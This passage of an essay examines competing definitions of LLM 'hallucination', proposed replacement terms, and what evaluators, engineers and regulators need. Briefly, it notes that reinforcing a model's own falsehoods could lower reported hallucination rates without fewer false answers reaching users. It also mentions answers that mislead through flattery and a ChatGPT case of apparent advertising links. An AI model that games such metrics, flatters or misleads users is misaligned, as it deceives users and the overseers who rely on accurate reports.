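The "Canberra" case leads to the opposite result, that one output can't determine the process that produced it. A ChatGPT error reported in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) is another example. Asked for two times the derivative of 3x², the model answered 12 instead of 12x. The paper attributes this to the model's having read "two times" as an instruction to differentiate twice. But differentiating 3x² twice gives 6, so on this explanation the model must also have doubled the result. It could just as well have worked out 12x and lost the x, which would give the same answer.

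More outputs usually help, because over many samples the model that guessed "Canberra" would sometimes say "Sydney" or "Perth". But even a complete record of replies may not reveal the mechanism. Two calculators could give the same answers for all 144 products up to 12 × 12, though one stores them and the other works each one out by repeated addition. If "knowing" a product just means being disposed to give it, both calculators know it and the record is enough. But applying a definition of hallucination that refers to the mechanism requires looking inside the system.

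### Requiring both a falsehood and a process

A hybrid definition requires a claim to be false and to meet a further condition on process or history. Berberette and colleagues report that many papers use something like the historical version, describing a hallucination as a false statement that isn't in the training data. A version based on process could require that the model guessed the false claim.

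Both hybrids exclude the lucky guess, the outdated prime minister and the copied height, and both include the invented court case. They differ over the false height in the brochure. The training data doesn't support it, so it meets the conditions that Berberette and colleagues report, but the model didn't guess it. The hybrids also differ over Obama's supposed birth in Chicago if the model reached it through a learned association, which is neither a plain guess nor a copy of a false statement.

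Hybrid definitions, which require both that an answer is false and that the model guessed it, probably come closest to what people mean when they complain about hallucinations. If a tool reports last year's tax rate, a user would more naturally call it out of date. But somebody has to establish both conditions. Suppose that 200 of a model's 1,000 answers are false and that it guessed 120 of these. A detector catches 80% of the guesses and wrongly flags 20% of the other false answers, so it reports 96 + 16 = 112 hallucinations. That total is close to the correct 120, but the detector missed 24 guesses and included 16 false answers that weren't guesses.

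The hallucination rate under a hybrid definition can also fall while users receive as many falsehoods as before. In the study by Atmakuru and Goyal, training reinforced false statements that models had made up themselves. If reinforcement turns a guess into something the model reliably retrieves, the statement no longer meets the process condition of the second hybrid definition, and the developer can report fewer hallucinations.

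A smaller problem with joining the conditions by "and" is that an answer can meet both even when guessing isn't what made it false. Suppose the model that named the prime minister on Monday had guessed, and was right by luck. On Tuesday its answer is both a guess and false, so it counts as a hallucination, but a model that had properly learned her name would be equally wrong on Tuesday. The definition could require that the answer be false *because* the model guessed, but then every verdict would depend on a causal explanation that evaluators would find hard to establish.

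### Keeping the word and naming the causes

Doctors diagnose anaemia when a patient's haemoglobin is below a reference level, which a laboratory can measure without knowing the cause. They look for the cause and name it separately, as in "iron-deficiency anaemia". Researchers could treat hallucination in the same way. The word "hallucination" would mean a mismatch with a stated reference, and a qualifier would give the cause if it is known. The copied height would be a hallucination relative to the facts, inherited from the training data. The extra date in the summary would be a harmless hallucination relative to the article.

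On this usage the lucky guess isn't a hallucination. The model that guessed "Canberra" still has a defect that its developer should want to fix, but "hallucination" doesn't need to cover that defect, because "guess" already describes it well, whether the answer is true or false.

A more serious difficulty is that stipulating a technical meaning doesn't remove the ordinary one. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni list "hallucination" among terms with "strategic polysemy", which combine a narrow technical definition with a broader, more human-like association. Their list is in a 2026 conference paper whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) similarly argues that labelling an error a hallucination influences how people perceive its origin.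 If so, an output-based definition may still leave readers thinking that something has gone wrong in a mind. Stating the reference would make papers clearer but wouldn't do much to change that impression.

### Splitting the word

Others would replace "hallucination" with several terms. The choice of terms matters because some can be applied by reading the text alone, while others require identifying what caused the error.

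Ariso and Bannister (2025), in *'AI lost the prompt!'*, draw on a distinction from Wittgenstein that they say none of the hundreds of published definitions has considered. In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein separated mistakes from irregularities. Someone who misremembers a date has made a mistake, which fits with what else he knows. If a friend suddenly believed that he had been living for years in a city where he had never lived, Wittgenstein wouldn't call that a mistake, because it would conflict with too much of what people have to take for granted before they can be right or wrong about anything.

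Ariso and Bannister apply this to AI outputs. Users can understand an error, but they can't make sense of an irregularity, because it violates certainties that meaningful language depends on. In answer to the Nobel question, "Haruki Murakami" would be an error, and "The winner was a Tuesday" would presumably be an irregularity. A reader can correct the error by supplying the right name, but it isn't clear what would count as correcting the irregularity.

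The distinction reflects a difference that a simple count of false claims leaves out. By the dependence test, though, it depends on the output and on what readers take for granted. It doesn't correspond to a difference in cause, since a model might produce either reply by guessing or through a fault in how it processed the question. It also corresponds poorly to danger, because hardly anyone would believe in a winner called Tuesday, while invented court cases, which have misled lawyers, count as errors on this account. Ariso and Bannister offer criteria for choosing words to replace "hallucination", but don't claim to have settled which ones.

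Berberette and colleagues instead divide hallucinations by cause, using six terms from psychology: source amnesia, the recency effect, the availability heuristic, suggestibility, cognitive dissonance and confabulation. The availability heuristic, for example, is people's tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily. Its counterpart in a model is heavy use of information that occurs often in the training data, which reasonably describes the link between Obama and Chicago.

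The other labels are harder to apply. The researchers asked a small Llama model to describe detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter, and it gave a short description. When they asked for a citation, it named and summarised a paper that doesn't exist. They call this source amnesia, after the human failure to remember where a piece of information came from. But a person with source amnesia may say that she can't remember. Inventing a paper sounds more like confabulation, another term on their list, and they accept that the categories overlap.

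They also discuss a change in GPT-4, which correctly answered in March 2023 that 17,077 is a prime number but answered in June that it isn't. They suggest that the cause may have been a recency effect, in which later human feedback outweighed earlier training, but acknowledge that outsiders can't be sure because the model isn't public. Terms that classify errors by their cause are of little use to people who can't find out what the cause was.

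Kristoffer Nielbo and Søren Dinesen Østergaard proposed terms that avoid this problem. According to Aarhus University's *New article discusses how we label false responses from AI-models*, they suggest "non sequitur" for some errors and "hasty generalization" for others, partly because "hallucination" is stigmatising. "Non sequitur" is an output-based term because readers can check whether a conclusion follows from what comes before it. But these names only fit faulty arguments. A reply that gives only a wrong birthday contains no argument, so it would need another name.

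### Dropping the word

Pantsar and Fabry (2024) make the most developed case for giving up the word "hallucination", in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*. They judge a metaphor by whether understanding one thing helps people understand another. A metaphor can fail because the two things aren't similar enough ("snakes are just big worms"), because no workable comparison connects them, or because the more familiar thing is itself unclear ("life is hell").

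They argue that "hallucination" fails in all three ways. Researchers disagree about what human hallucinations are and how they arise. Hallucinations are conscious perceptual experiences, which chatbots show no evidence of having. Hallucinations also occur in perception, whereas producing language is a kind of action, so a chatbot's errors in producing language would not be hallucinations even if it had experiences.

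Pantsar and Fabry think "confabulation" does little better. Narrowing it to false memories makes its meaning clearer, but then it applies to people who seem to remember events in their own lives, and a chatbot has no such events to remember. They object that even the soft version of "bullshit" assumes a speaker with an agenda. They add that the argument for hard bullshit shifts from having intentions to having intentions attributed by others, and from the chatbot to its developers. A 2026 version of their article in *Synthese* concentrates on hallucinating and bullshitting.

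One reply is that technical terms often outgrow the metaphors they started from, as "computer virus" has. Pantsar and Fabry answer that chatbots are different because many people are unsure whether the description is a metaphor. Hardly anyone believes that a thermostat really wants the room to be warm, but a user who reads that a chatbot hallucinates may conclude that it has experiences. That is a good reason to use the word carefully in newspapers and product descriptions. It is a weaker reason for care in a research paper that defines its terms, and it doesn't settle whether the category itself is useful.

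The replacements they suggest include "factually incorrect", "inaccurate", "wrong" and "undesired". In the constructed cases, "factually incorrect" matches the truth column. Anyone who adopts it accepts an output-based definition, at least for factual questions, and gives up a term for true but unsupported additions to a summary. "Undesired" is much broader, because it depends on what someone wanted. An accurate but insulting reply is undesired, and a tourist might welcome the extra date in the summary even if an editor would not.

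Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, go further and object even to calling AI output "mistakes", a word in Pantsar and Fabry's title, or writing that a system "makes up" facts. In their view, such language encourages misplaced trust and hides the responsibility of the people who build these systems. They would instead describe what people use a system to do, and its inputs and outputs. Bender's own term, "undesirable output", fits this advice because it describes a text and leaves the judgement to its readers. In June 2026, the two published a guide on the subject in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000.

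In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that a programmer who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" may persuade himself that it understands something. He recommended calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it implemented part of understanding. The same test works on definitions of hallucination. If we use "H17" for any output with at least one false claim according to a stated reference, Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on errors still holds, and so do the benchmark results. But the suggestion that the model misperceived the world loses its support, which came only from the word "hallucination".

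In August 2026, someone asked the AP Stylebook, a usage guide for journalists, to ban "hallucinate" as an "inaccurate, industry-friendly term" (PetaPixel, *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes*, 2026). That November, Simon Fraser University's *'Glosslighting' the public* (2026) presented a study of 30 AI jargon terms. The researchers accuse the industry of using such jargon to obscure harms and avoid scrutiny. According to Inc. Russia, they think "hallucination" can make an error seem accidental, and they prefer to speak of generating false information and of system flaws for which developers are responsible.

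As Inc. Russia points out, the study is a critical analysis of language, not an experiment on consumer behavior. Bender and Inie cite research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than phrases like "decision support systems", so names can matter, but that finding is about a different term. An experiment could give two groups of readers the same report of a false answer, calling it a "hallucination" for one group and a "false statement" for the other, and then ask who was to blame and how much they would trust the next answer.

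### What evaluators and engineers need

Someone testing a closed commercial model has its replies and little else, so they can directly apply only an output-based definition. The most useful improvement to such a definition is to state the reference and count abstentions separately. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) reproduces a commercial comparison that lists Claude 3.7 as having the lowest hallucination rate, "i.e. highest accuracy rate", of 17%. The two phrases mean the same thing only if a model answers every question. A model that rarely abstains can be more accurate and still produce more falsehoods, as in the comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5-mini.

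Engineers who have to repair a model need to know more, because each cause calls for a different response:

| Why the answer is false | Likely repair | Where to look for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model guessed | Train it to abstain | Repeated answers, and possibly activations |
| The facts have changed | Newer data or a search tool | The date on which the training data end |
| The data contained the falsehood | Correct or remove the documents | The training data |
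| The model departed from what it knows | Change the prompt or what training rewards | Answers to plainer versions of the question |

Cheang and colleagues' refusal experiments are a reason to take the first row seriously, since training on one kind of error didn't carry over well to another. But activations appear only in that row, and even there they are optional. Engineers mostly need a record of causes alongside the count of false answers. They don't need the word "hallucination" to apply to one cause and not the others, since a team that restricted it to guesses would still have to fix the other three causes.

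### What regulators need

In its 2024 guidance on generative AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses "confabulation" for false content that a system presents confidently and that may mislead users. The term also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts something earlier in the same conversation. Despite the clinical name, the definition in effect keeps the idea of a mismatch and refers only to texts, facts and the effect on readers. Two systems with the same conversation would therefore be judged the same way even if their weights differed.

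European data protection authorities have treated hallucination as a problem of accuracy. Li and colleagues describe a British consultation on how the legal principle of accuracy applies to the outputs of generative AI, and a Swedish report that treats the principle as a way to reduce hallucinations through measures such as document retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review. The complaints behind such rules rarely depend on how a model works. When a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely said he had murdered his children. The harm to him would have been the same whether the model had guessed this or copied it from a malicious website.

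Li and colleagues nevertheless think regulators rely too heavily on accuracy. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which a more accurate model can do more harm because people stop checking its answers. If checking an answer always reveals an error, this happens only when the share of answers left unchecked grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and users check 95% of its answers, so that 0.5% of all answers are uncaught errors. A better model that is wrong only 1% of the time, but whose answers nobody checks, leaves 1% uncaught, which is twice as many. If users had been checking only 80% of the old model's answers, however, 2% would have been uncaught errors, and the better model would halve that. Whether the paradox occurs therefore depends on the users, and probably differs between a law firm and a homework app.

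Their other main argument is that an answer can mislead without being inaccurate, through flattery, selective emphasis or a false impression of consensus. This is true and important, but their taxonomy of hallucinations includes many such faults, along with an excessively deferential tone and poorer answers to badly written prompts. A reply could therefore be a hallucination without containing any false or unsupported claims. If a law prohibited hallucinations in this sense, a company would find it very hard to tell whether it had complied. It seems better to have one rule about accuracy and another about manipulation, each with its own test.

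An example from Li and colleagues shows the problem with using the word this flexibly. Users reported that ChatGPT had inserted what looked like advertising into unrelated conversations, including a working link to a nutrition programme during a discussion of sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed the incidents to hallucination, but Li and colleagues observe that it may be technically difficult to rule out that developers intended such an influence. Under the truth definition, a working link to a real product need not be a hallucination. The engineer was instead describing the process that produced the output, and users had no way to check that explanation. If the legal meaning of "hallucination" depended on internal states, companies would often hold most of the evidence about whether their own products had hallucinated. A regulator can avoid relying on a company's account by defining the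 fault by what appeared on the screen, and requiring the company to disclose its logs and training records when responsibility depends on the cause.
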